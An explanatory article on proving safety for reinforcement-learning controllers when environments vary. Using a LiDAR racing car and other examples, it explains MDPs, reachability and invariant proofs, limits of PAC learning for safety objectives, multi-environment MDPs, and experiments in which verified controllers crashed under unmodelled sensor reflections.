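# Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Variable Environments

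## What does it mean to prove that a learned controller is safe?

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself until the scores are high. The result is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the network will do in a situation that never came up in training. Formal verification, an older discipline used in chip design and software, aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Research on safety guarantees for reinforcement learning tries to combine the two to prove that a learned controller will never, or almost never, do something unsafe. Any such proof is about a mathematical model of the controller's surroundings, so it may not apply when the real surroundings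 differ from the model or change while the controller runs.

### A car that learns to steer

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car through a series of hallways, a setup simple enough to illustrate most of the basic terms. The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, a laser range finder. A full scan sends out 1,081 rays and measures the distance along each to the first obstacle, up to five metres. Ten times a second, the network receives 21 to 61 of these distances, depending on the version, and outputs a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to either side. The throttle is fixed, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and every corner is a 90-degree right turn.

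The policy, or controller, is the rule that turns distances into a steering angle. Training it requires a reward, which is the score for each step. Ivanov and colleagues gave the car 10 points for every step without a crash and subtracted 100 for hitting a wall. To discourage jerky driving, they also subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering command, except in the corners. The learning algorithm drives the simulated car repeatedly and adjusts the network's numbers to increase the total reward, without needing equations for the car.

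Theorists describe this situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states, an initial state, a set of available actions for each state, and a transition function that assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over next states. For the car, a state is four numbers (two for position, one each for speed and heading) and an action is a steering angle. The transitions come from the bicycle model, a standard set of equations for vehicles that steer with the front wheels. It has no randomness in it, so all the probability sits on a single next state. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the car got there. With a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards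 count for less, the optimal policy is the one that maximises the expected sum

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The car's policy receives distances, though, not coordinates. An observation model therefore uses the car's position and heading and the location of the walls to compute, by trigonometry, what each ray would measure.

A policy with a high expected reward can still crash. Over seven seconds, or 70 steps, the car can earn at most 700 points. If a crash ends the run, the worst outcome is a crash at the very start, which scores 800 points below that maximum. A policy that crashes in one run out of a thousand therefore loses at most 0.8 points on average, about 0.1 percent of the maximum, which is too little to notice on a training curve. The usual fix is to add a second score for costs and require its expected, discounted sum to stay below a threshold. Goodall and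 colleagues object that this bounds only an average, not individual runs, and that a policy can lower its discounted cost by committing violations later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a crash at the start.

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour counts as safe or successful. Many authors write theirs in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and F φ means that it holds at some step. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove G ¬near for the first seven seconds, where "near" is true whenever a wall is closer than 0.3 metres. This is a safety property, which Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe as "bad things never happen". A liveness property requires that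 something good eventually happen, for example that the car get round the corner. Safety alone can be easy to satisfy, since a car that never moves also satisfies G ¬near.

### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as taking three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run that ends in a violation, and some tools return a checkable proof with a yes. In the hallway example, Φ is the 0.3-metre rule, S is the trained network, and E is everything else, including the equations of motion, the walls and the trigonometry of the rays. The paper's driving examples include the whole vehicle in S. For a learned policy, it is more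 useful to include only the network in S, so that the environment covers everything the policy acts on and observes through, including physics, layout, sensors and any other agents.

E is hard to model, and Seshia and colleagues put it first among five challenges (the others concern specifications, models of learning components, proof engines and design methods). In the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, engineers know exactly where the system ends and its surroundings begin. They may not know how the surroundings will behave, but they can over-approximate by letting E include every behaviour that could happen and some that could not. The proof is then safe to rely on because it covers whatever the surroundings actually do. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to list all the variables that matter, so nobody can be sure that E includes everything that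 could happen. Even where engineers know the variables, over-approximating produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. For example, if E lets other drivers do anything, some driver can always cause a collision.

Learning E from data shifts the difficulty to the data and features, because the learned model can only be as good as they are. Seshia and colleagues insist that E include the remaining uncertainty about the model's parameters. They propose instead that the designer derive the weakest possible assumptions about the environment under which Φ holds, and that the system monitor whether those assumptions still hold while it runs. In 2017 they could report this only for simple cases.

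The simulator in which the policy learned is often yet another environment to keep track of. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, worked on a highway-driving problem that came with a written description and a simulator, and found that the two disagreed. Even after they tried to repair the mismatch, verification turned up numerous counterexamples in networks trained in the simulator. From here on, a variable environment means one that can differ between training, verification and use, or change during use. The proof applies to the environment used for verification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system, and that in the past engineers matched the two by hand, ad hoc.

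### The network alone and the closed loop

Much work on verifying neural networks tries to prove that a single pass through the network maps every input in one region to an output in another. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how little such a proof can establish about safety. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a huge table of turn commands from an MDP, and a later proposal compressed the table a thousandfold into 45 small networks, which became a popular verification benchmark. A typical property to verify was that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

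Bak and Tran combined the networks with equations of flight and searched for near-collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable conditions, their method found near-collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. They did obtain a safety proof, but only for cases where the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid.

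The analysis covers the closed loop, in which the policy and environment run together and each feeds the other. Closed-loop verification is now a recognised problem class with its own category in a yearly tool competition, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) define one step of the loop as taking a state x to f(x, N(x)), where N is the network and f is the response of the environment. The system is unsafe exactly if some permitted starting state leads to a bad state after some number of steps.

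For a single pass through a network of the common piecewise-linear type, the corresponding question is hard but solvable (NP-complete). For the loop with unlimited k, Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can answer it in every case, even when f only returns the network's output as the next state. Their proof builds a network that performs one step of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer. Running the loop then runs the machine, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the loop reaches a given state could solve the halting problem.

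### Reachable sets and invariants

One way around this result is to limit the proof to a fixed period of time. Reachability analysis starts from the whole set of permitted starting states, for the car a band 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway, and computes all the states the car could be in at each time step up to seven seconds. If none of these sets touches the forbidden zone along the walls, the property holds for all of the infinitely many starting points, but only for those seven seconds. The exact sets usually can't be computed, so the tools compute larger, simpler sets that are certain to contain them. The excess carries over from step to step, and eventually the computed set may overlap a wall that no run of the model would come near. The tool then can't prove anything, and the remedy is to cut the starting band into thin slices and analyse each one separately. Laser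 readings add to the excess because some of them change sharply with the car's heading. When a car 75 centimetres from a wall turns by one degree, the length of a ray 10 degrees off the perpendicular changes by two or three millimetres, while that of a ray 80 degrees off, running almost along the wall, changes by nearly half a metre.

The alternative is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, excludes every unsafe state, and, if true before a step, is still true after it. Prebet and colleagues explain the idea with a car on a line. Its position p must stay positive, and the controller sets the velocity v directly, choosing again after at most T seconds. If every choice satisfies p + Tv > 0, the car cannot reach zero before the next choice, so p is still positive then and the argument repeats indefinitely. The proof doesn't require computing a trajectory, and it covers any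 controller that obeys the rule. To show that a network N obeys it, one checks that p + T·N(p) > 0 for every positive p, which again involves only a single pass through the network. Prebet and colleagues also proved that a much longer rule of this kind prevents collisions with a second car in a highway lane, on trips of any length. The drawbacks are that somebody has to find the invariant, and that a network fails the check if it breaks the rule in even one permitted state.

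Invariants are one kind of certificate, a function over states whose properties, once checked, imply safety or success. A barrier function, for example, is at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and no step can change its value from nonpositive to positive. In environments with randomness, the certificate can be a supermartingale. This is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and has an expected value that does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state x is then at most V(x).

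### How strong a guarantee can be

Guarantees come in three strengths, illustrated here with invented figures for the car. A worst-case guarantee covers every case the model includes: "From any starting point in the band, and with every laser reading off by up to two centimetres, the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds." A probabilistic guarantee uses given probabilities to bound the chance of failure: "If each ray fails independently with probability 0.001 at each step, the car comes too close to a wall in at most one run in a hundred." A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee uses data when the probabilities are unknown, and gives both a confidence level and a bound on the failure rate: "With 99 percent confidence, the car comes too close to a wall in less than one percent of hallways like those sampled."

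In the last sentence, the one percent is the risk, and the 99 percent allows for the chance that the sample was lucky. Suppose a finished policy drives n randomly drawn hallways without a failure. If its true risk were one percent or more, the probability of this would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 0.01 at n = 459. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure.

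The three kinds of guarantee rest on different knowledge, so they don't form a simple ranking. Goodall and colleagues explain this for shields, which override a policy's unsafe actions. A conservative model of the dynamics supports worst-case guarantees, known transition probabilities support probabilistic ones, and a model learned from data supports statements with high confidence or an empirical calibration. The guarantees also fail under different conditions. The worst-case guarantee for the car no longer applies once a single reading is off by three centimetres. The PAC guarantee still applies then if such readings also occurred in the sample, but it lapses when the car moves to a different building.

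### Five kinds of variation

Which assumption gives way depends on what varies.

| Kind of variation | In the hallway | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parameters | tyre grip, motor strength, length of the car | the transition function |
| Layout | width of the hallways, angle and order of the corners | the observation model and the set of unsafe states |
| Sensing | noise, dead rays, reflecting surfaces | the observation model |
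| Other agents | a second car, a pedestrian | the state, which grows, and the transitions, which now depend on someone else's choices |
| Drift during use | a battery that runs down, tyres that wear | any of these, in the middle of a run or between runs |

Physical parameters are the easiest to handle, because they are usually a few numbers that an engineer can bound. Prebet and colleagues let the available braking power lie anywhere between two limits. Layout has no such short description, so Ivanov and colleagues made all corners alike, which means any track amounts to a square. A corner at another angle would need new formulas for the sensor's rays. Sensor errors can also be much larger than noise. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the reading looks as if there were no obstacle in that direction.

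When other agents are present, a worst-case guarantee has to restrict what they may do. Bak and Tran point out that no avoidance system can be safe against an intruder that is faster and manoeuvres to collide, and the intruder in their work flies straight. Prebet and colleagues let the second car on the highway brake and accelerate at any time, within fixed limits. If a quantity drifts, measuring it before the start is not enough, but a proof can still cover it by allowing it to take any value within its bounds at every step. Prebet and colleagues treat both braking power and reaction time this way.

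When environments differ only in numerical values, existing extensions of the MDP can model the variation. In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities depend on parameters such as grip, and each setting of the parameters is one environment. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of an exact value, and a robust MDP allows more general sets of probabilities. Variation in layout or other agents is harder to model this way because a new corridor or a second car can change the set of states.

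## Why does a safety proof for one environment not hold in another?

Strictly speaking, a safety proof for one environment establishes nothing about any other. A small error in modelling the environment reduces safety only slightly over a fixed number of steps, but can reduce it greatly over unlimited time. Further problems arise when the transition probabilities are unknown, when two possible environments require opposite actions, and when covering many environments at once takes more computation than is available.

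### Small errors over unlimited time

Suppose the car from the hallway example stays safe by repeating one action that never fails in the model. In the real hallway, this action fails with probability e at every step, independently of earlier steps. The car then stays safe for T steps with probability (1 − e)^T. In the model, e = 0, so this probability is 1 for every T. For any e above 0, the probability shrinks towards 0 as T grows, so the car eventually crashes with probability 1.

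The hallway car makes ten decisions a second. With e = 0.0001, its chance of surviving is about 0.990 in a ten-second test (100 steps) and about 0.368 in a run of almost 17 minutes (10,000 steps).

If the car's chance of failure at each step, e, is even slightly above 0, its probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. No finite test can show that e is exactly 0. Even if e were one in a million, the car would get through 100,000 steps without a failure about nine times out of ten.

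The best policy can change just as abruptly, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They call a specification robust if an optimal policy for a slightly wrong model is still close to optimal in the real environment, and they show that "stay safe forever" is not robust. For example, the car might have to choose between circling a track and jumping a gap to a platform where it is safe forever. In the model, circling never fails and the jump always fails. In reality, circling fails with probability 0.001 per step and the jump succeeds with probability 0.001. Circling forever is then bound to end in a crash, so the best real policy is to jump at once. In the model, that policy always crashes, which makes it the worst possible one, even though no transition probability differs by more than 0.001 between the model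 and reality.

Discounted rewards are robust, which is one reason learning algorithms work well with them. A car that earns one point per safe step, with a discount factor of 0.99, has an expected total of 100 points if e = 0 and about 99 if e = 0.0001. The expected score falls by only about one percent, but the probability of staying safe forever falls from 1 to 0.

A guarantee over unlimited time may not hold in a new environment, even if that environment is close to the model. A guarantee over limited time does carry over, but it weakens by an amount that can be calculated. The chance of a crash within T steps is at most e times T, so a car that has to survive 10,000 steps with 99 percent probability needs an e of at most about one in a million. A worst-case proof that doesn't use probabilities still holds when they change, as long as no transition that the model excluded becomes possible.

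Unlimited-time guarantees are also possible if the risk per step keeps falling fast enough. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own risk allowance and requires the allowances to total no more than the permitted risk. For example, allowances of 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on add up to 0.01 over infinitely many steps, but each step then requires verifying a smaller risk than the last.

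### Learning an unknown environment

A reinforcement learner usually does not know the transition probabilities, and neither does an engineer who moves a controller into a new building, so both have to collect data. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee would use the number of states and actions, an accuracy ε and a failure rate δ to calculate how many samples, N, it needs. After N samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, it would output a policy whose chance of meeting the specification is within ε of the best possible. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

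No PAC learning algorithm can exist for "never reach an unsafe state" or "eventually reach the goal". Two groups proved this independently in 2021. Alur and colleagues used a close variant of the PAC definition, one that limits how often the algorithm may output a bad policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a formula in linear temporal logic has a PAC learning algorithm if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies it.

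The small example in Yang and colleagues can be restated with two buildings, A and B, each with a lobby that has a left door and a right door. At every step the car pushes one door, which opens with a small probability p; otherwise the car stays in the lobby. In building A the left door leads to a level yard, where the car is safe forever, and the right door leads to a staircase. In building B the doors are swapped. Each building has a perfectly safe policy, which is to keep pushing the door to the yard.

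A learning algorithm that has seen a single door open knows which building it is in. But with probability (1 − p)^N, no door opens in N pushes. The data then fit both buildings equally well, and whatever policy the algorithm outputs, it can't be near-optimal in both, because its chances of reaching the yard in A and in B add up to 1. In at least one of the buildings the algorithm must therefore fail with probability ½(1 − p)^N or more. Keeping this below δ requires

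N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 2,300 pushes if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The algorithm must choose N without knowing p, so no N is large enough for every p. Yang and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to every formula whose truth can't be decided within a fixed number of steps.

Alur and colleagues derive the contradiction differently. They take two environments that have no near-optimal policy in common and run the supposed algorithm for 2N + 1 rounds in a third environment where nothing ever fails. They make the failure probability in the original pair so small that, with 90 percent probability, data from either one would look the same as data from the failure-free run. If the guarantee were true, then for each of the two environments there would be at least a 0.8 probability that most of the policies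 in the run are near-optimal for that environment. Both cannot happen in the same run, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

Yang and colleagues tested existing learning algorithms on the example with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 percent of the time. In practice, the user would not know p and so could not tell whether training had run long enough.

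A time limit restores the guarantee. In the lobby example, if the car only has to stay off the stairs for T steps, the chance that any door opens in that time is at most pT. If pT is below ε, every policy is good enough and the algorithm doesn't need to know the building. If pT is above ε, a door will probably open during a long enough training run. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the threshold for p is one in a million, so about 3 million pushes are enough for 95 percent confidence whatever p is.

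Knowledge about the environment can replace the time limit. Some algorithms need to know the smallest nonzero transition probability. If an engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then after an action has been tried 4,603 times without a failure, the engineer can conclude with 99 percent confidence that it cannot fail. This lower bound also removes the jump at e = 0, because no values between 0 and 0.001 remain.

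According to Alur and colleagues, Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm requires knowing which transitions are possible. Yang and colleagues add that its guarantee depends on how long the process takes to settle into a steady state, which is generally unknown as well. In Goodall and Belardinelli's shielding method, an estimated model supports only a statistical guarantee, based on checking a limited number of steps ahead. Without a model, the method guarantees that its risk estimates converge.

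Convergence is weaker than a PAC guarantee because it puts no limit on the number of samples. In 2021, Alur and colleagues did not know of an algorithm that converges to the best policy for every temporal-logic formula without extra information. For reachability alone, Palasamudram, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee have since announced an algorithm that is guaranteed to be optimal in the limit, in a paper listed in the references of *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026). Alternatively, an algorithm can report the accuracy it has reached when its time runs out, but Yang and colleagues point out that the reported error can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

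These results mean that no amount of data fixed in advance is enough on its own to guarantee safety in a new environment for unlimited time. A guarantee also needs either a time limit or a fact about the environment that the data don't contain. The results don't rule out learning controllers that work.

### Environments that need opposite actions

Now suppose the engineer knows both buildings exactly, the doors open at the first push, and the only unknown is which building the car is in. A policy that pushes the left door with probability x is safe with probability x in building A and 1 − x in building B. The best guarantee that covers both buildings is therefore a ½ probability of safety, achieved by choosing the door with a coin flip. A policy that always makes the same choice is certain to fail in one of the buildings. More training or a larger network would not help, because no better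 policy exists.

Theorists study this situation as a multi-environment MDP, a finite list of MDPs that can differ only in their transitions. The task is to find one policy for all of them, judged by its probability of success in the worst one. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, contrast this with parameter synthesis, which often looks for one environment in which every policy succeeds. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, also study the average probability of success, weighted by a prior belief about which environment is the real one. The two standards can lead to very different policies. If nine buildings out of ten are like A, always pushing the left door is safe 90 percent of the time but never safe in building B.

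Whether one policy can be safe in both buildings depends on what it can observe before it has to commit to an action. If a sign in the corridor reads "A" or "B", a policy that remembers the sign is safe in both. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possibilities with a pack of cards. One card is missing from a pack of 52, and a player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes before naming the missing card. If she waits until she has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, she wins with probability 1. In a variant, the pack has one duplicate card instead, and the best she can do is name the card that has come up most often. Her chance of being right approaches 1 as she keeps drawing but never reaches it.

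The player can look at cards without risk, but a car on an unfamiliar floor may have no harmless way to measure the grip, and in the lobby without a sign, opening a door is the only way to learn anything. The policy also needs memory. A network like the hallway car's receives only the current distances, so it could not use a sign the car passed ten seconds earlier.

An algorithm can decide whether a list of environments has a good common policy, at least for the most important questions. Some of the same questions are undecidable for a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the policy cannot see the full state. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the difference to when the uncertainty arises. In a multi-environment MDP it concerns only the initial choice of environment, whereas in a POMDP new hidden events can occur throughout the run. The comparison below combines their results with those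 of Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, and with older results that both papers cite.

| Question | One MDP | One POMDP | A list of MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can policies get the probability of success as close to 1 as desired? | polynomial time | undecidable | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time for any fixed number of environments |
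| Can a policy earn a given expected reward in a fixed number of steps? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, if the policy sees only its current observation and the time | polynomial time | NP-complete | ∃R-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes a very long time. The class ∃R lies between them and contains problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The hardest problems in each class are called "complete", and nobody has a fast general algorithm for any of them.

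The bottom row matters most for networks without memory. Restricting the policy to the current state and time loses nothing with one MDP, and the problem stays easy, but with a list of MDPs the restriction lowers performance and the problem is still hard. Bovy and colleagues also found cases where extra memory makes planning easier. When the policy receives no observations, planning is NP-complete if the controller has at least as many memory states as there are environments, but ∃R-complete if it is limited to a fixed fraction of that number.

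They also show that planning becomes PSPACE-complete when there are several possible mappings from states to sensor readings, even if all the environments share the same physics and each gives every state a distinct reading.

The problem is manageable for a short list of environments when the required probability of success is close to 1, but lower targets are harder. For example, deciding whether a single policy can succeed with probability 0.9 in every environment is NP-hard even for two environments without loops, and even if the answer may be slightly inexact. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm for this problem that uses doubly exponential memory.

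A list also covers only the environments on it. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a policy with unlimited memory can be optimal for a sample of environments and do badly in a new one, much as a statistical model can overfit. The lobby example rules out a common safe policy only when environments demand opposite irreversible actions and give no warning. An engineer who meets such a pair can add a sensor that tells the two apart, make the action reversible, or exclude one building from the intended range of use.

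### When the computation is the obstacle

Even when a common safe policy exists, proving it safe may be impossible for any algorithm, or may take too much computation to be practical. Verifying the neural-network loop of Schilling and Zimmermann is undecidable over unlimited time. Reachability is also undecidable for general hybrid systems, even without a neural network. A hybrid system combines continuous quantities with sudden switches between modes, such as a car's speed and its gear changes.

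The standard argument again builds a two-counter machine. Each counter is stored in its own real variable, which equals 2^(−m) when the counter is m. The system halves the variable to add one to the counter and doubles it to subtract one. A counter is zero exactly when its variable equals 1. The modes serve as the lines of the program, and the rest of the argument is the same as for the neural network.

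The theorem rules out a verifier that takes an arbitrary hybrid model and always returns the right answer. It doesn't show that any particular car is impossible to analyze, because the construction needs infinite precision. A counter at 50 corresponds to an x below 10^(−15), which no physical sensor could tell from zero. Verifiers for restricted kinds of systems remain possible, as do verifiers that sometimes return no answer.

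Reachability tools that compute larger sets than necessary sometimes give no answer, and this happens sooner the faster the excess grows. Suppose that the state is a point in the plane, and that each step of the model turns the plane by 45 degrees around the origin. If the starting states form an upright square with side 1, the square turns but does not grow. A tool that stores every set as an upright box needs a box with side √2 to contain the tilted square. The next step turns that whole box, so the tool needs a box with side 2. After ten steps the side is 32, and after twenty it is 1,024, although the true set is still a square with side 1.

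Slicing the starting set delays this error growth but requires many more boxes. To end with boxes of side 1 after ten steps, the tool must start with 1,024 small squares, and for twenty steps it needs about a million. A tool that lets its boxes turn along with the states would avoid the problem in this example. But when the loop includes a neural network and sensor formulas, each step usually adds new approximation errors, and the total error may grow quickly again. If the environment varies, the tool must also cover a range for each unknown parameter. Cutting the ranges of five parameters into ten slices each gives 100,000 combinations to analyse. A proof is therefore usually feasible only for a short time, a small region or narrow parameter ranges.

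Models with finitely many states avoid these errors, but uncertainty about their probabilities can make them computationally demanding too. If a robust MDP allows any set of possible probabilities, that set can be a finite list of environments, so a general method would have to solve the multi-environment problems in the table. Finding the best policy that depends only on the state and the time is then at least as hard as the ∃R-complete case.

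For this reason, most methods assume that the uncertainty is rectangular. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the probabilities for each pair of state s and action a vary within their own set U(s, a), independently of all other pairs. The guaranteed probability V(s) of staying safe from state s, for a given number of remaining steps, then follows from the values V′ for one step fewer:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V′(s′) ],

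where the sum runs over the next states s′, and V(s) is 0 if s is unsafe. The computation looks at one pair of state and action at a time, and never has to ask whether the worst case here is compatible with the worst case there. Interval MDPs have this form, and their algorithms rely on it. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent of each other but lets the actions within a state depend on one another.

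The independence assumption is often false because one physical cause affects many states. In an example from Rickard and colleagues, wind may push a drone into an obstacle on the left or one on the right, but is unlikely to do both. Suppose a flight passes ten places where wind from the west causes a crash with probability 0.01, and ten where wind from the east does so with the same probability. With a steady wind from either side, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The rectangular model assumes the worst wind direction at every place, which gives a risk of about 18.2 percent.

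The lobby is an extreme case. With a sign in the corridor, a policy that remembers the sign is certain to be safe in both buildings. Under s-rectangularity, the behaviour of the doors no longer has to match the sign, so the best guarantee falls to ½. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, each door may lead to the stairs regardless of where the other leads. The best guarantee is then 0 because both doors may lead to the stairs, although they don't in either actual building.

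A rectangular set that contains all the real environments is still safe to use, because a policy proven safe for the whole set is safe in each of them. But if the computation finds no such policy, the engineer cannot tell whether no single policy is safe in all the real environments or whether the model has combined them into one that does not exist.

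## How have verified controllers fared when conditions changed?

The hallway car from the earlier examples is a real one-tenth-scale racing car, so its designers could compare what they had proved with what the car did. In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that receive 21 laser rays, tried to verify each one, and drove all twelve in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They trained six controllers with the learning algorithm DDPG and six with another, TD3. DDPG trains a second network alongside the controller to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. TD3 trains two such networks, which makes learning more stable.

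The team used Verisig for the proofs, a tool that rewrites the network as a hybrid system and joins it to the equations for the car and the laser. Verisig computes reachable sets for seven seconds of driving, one slice of the starting band at a time. The team began with slices half a centimetre wide and tried thinner ones when a proof failed. Seven of the twelve controllers passed. For four others, the tool had not finished after ten hours on slices of one millimetre, and it crashed on the remaining controller. An unfinished proof does not mean a controller is unsafe.

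Each controller then drove ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car hit no wall in seven seconds. The table groups the results by verification outcome.

| Controllers | Verification | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG | passed, with 2 mm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
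| 4 trained with DDPG | unfinished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3 | passed, with 5 mm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All 12 | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

The two controllers in the first row had passed verification, yet in the uncovered hallway one crashed in all ten runs and the other in eight. Ivanov and colleagues traced the crashes to the laser. Their observation model assumes that every ray comes back from a wall, but in the uncovered hallway, shiny surfaces deflected some rays, and several could go missing at once near the corner. The proofs did not apply to such inputs. Covering the surfaces did not remove all the faults, and the seven verified controllers still crashed in 6 of their 70 runs in the covered hallway.

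With the reflective surfaces covered, the controllers that passed verification were safe in 91 percent of runs and the other five in 90 percent. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in these conditions, but the results don't support this as a comparison between controllers. They do support the claim that the laser model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects.

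In the uncovered hallway, the learning algorithm made the largest difference. The TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Slice width was also a partial warning sign, because a network needs thinner slices if its steering changes sharply with small changes in its input. The two verified controllers that needed 2 mm slices were the two that failed, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

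Once the team knew about the fault, they reproduced it by simulating four of the controllers with five rays randomly missing around the corner. In simulation, the four controllers completed 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of their runs safely. In the real uncovered hallway, they had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs safely. Neither training algorithm produced a controller that could withstand the missing rays.

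### Adding the reflections to the model

If the proof failed because the model had no reflections, an obvious remedy is to add them. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, using 115 recorded runs of the same car. They kept the trigonometric laser model and trained a network to predict, from the car's position and heading and the ideal scan, which of the 21 rays would be lost. For those rays, the model substitutes the laser's maximum range. A network that output the distances directly would work less well. Because networks are continuous, it would also produce every reading between the distance to the wall and the maximum range, and the verifier would have to account for all of them.

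The team then trained a denoiser, a network that turns a scan with lost rays back into an ideal one, and fed its output to a TD3 controller from 2019. They used Verisig to prove that this combination gets round the corner safely from anywhere in the 20-centimetre starting band.

The new proof covers reflections only as the network predicts them. The version of the network used in the proof got all 21 rays right in 87 percent of scans, but these were its training scans, because the team had too few runs to set any aside for testing. The predicted reflections also seem to have been easier to handle than real ones. When Waite and colleagues simulated four of the 2019 controllers with this noise model and no denoiser, all four did better than on the real car. Three were safe in 88 to 98 percent of simulated runs and 80 to 90 percent of real ones, a difference that may be due to chance because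 each had only ten real runs. The fourth was safe in 29 percent of simulated runs but crashed in all ten real ones, which would have only about a 3 percent chance of happening if its true safety rate on the real car were 29 percent.

Waite and colleagues left testing the denoiser on the real car to future work. The controller they chose had already been safe without a denoiser in nine of ten runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered, so a test would need many more than ten runs to show an improvement. A hallway with different shiny surfaces would need new recordings and a new proof, although the trigonometric part of the model could be reused.

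### Estimating the risk of transfer

Engineers can also forgo a worst-case proof and use simulated runs to estimate how much worse a controller performs when the sensor changes. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give each run of a simulated car a margin, which is the car's smallest distance to the walls minus the required minimum, so it is negative if the car came too close. From many runs, they compute the margin that, with 95 percent confidence, the car achieves in at least 90 percent of runs.

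They trained six controllers for the hallway and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three laser models. The first was the ideal laser with a little random noise, on which the controllers had trained. The second had five randomly chosen rays dead for the whole run. The third was a generative network trained on the real scans from 2019. With the ideal laser, all six controllers could be certified as keeping the required distance in 90 percent of runs, with 3.7 to 9.1 centimetres to spare. None could be certified with the other two models. They fell short by 2.6 to 16.5 centimetres with dead rays and by 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres with the generative network.

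The ranking changed too. The controller with the largest margin on the ideal laser did worst on the learned one, and the controller that did best on the learned laser had been second to last on the ideal one. This result, from Cleaveland and colleagues' racing-car experiment, does not fit their suggestion that the controller with the lowest risk in the original model is likely to do best on the real system. They report a smaller discrepancy for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The dead-ray model is crude but predicted performance better, since controllers that did well on it also tended to do well on the learned laser.

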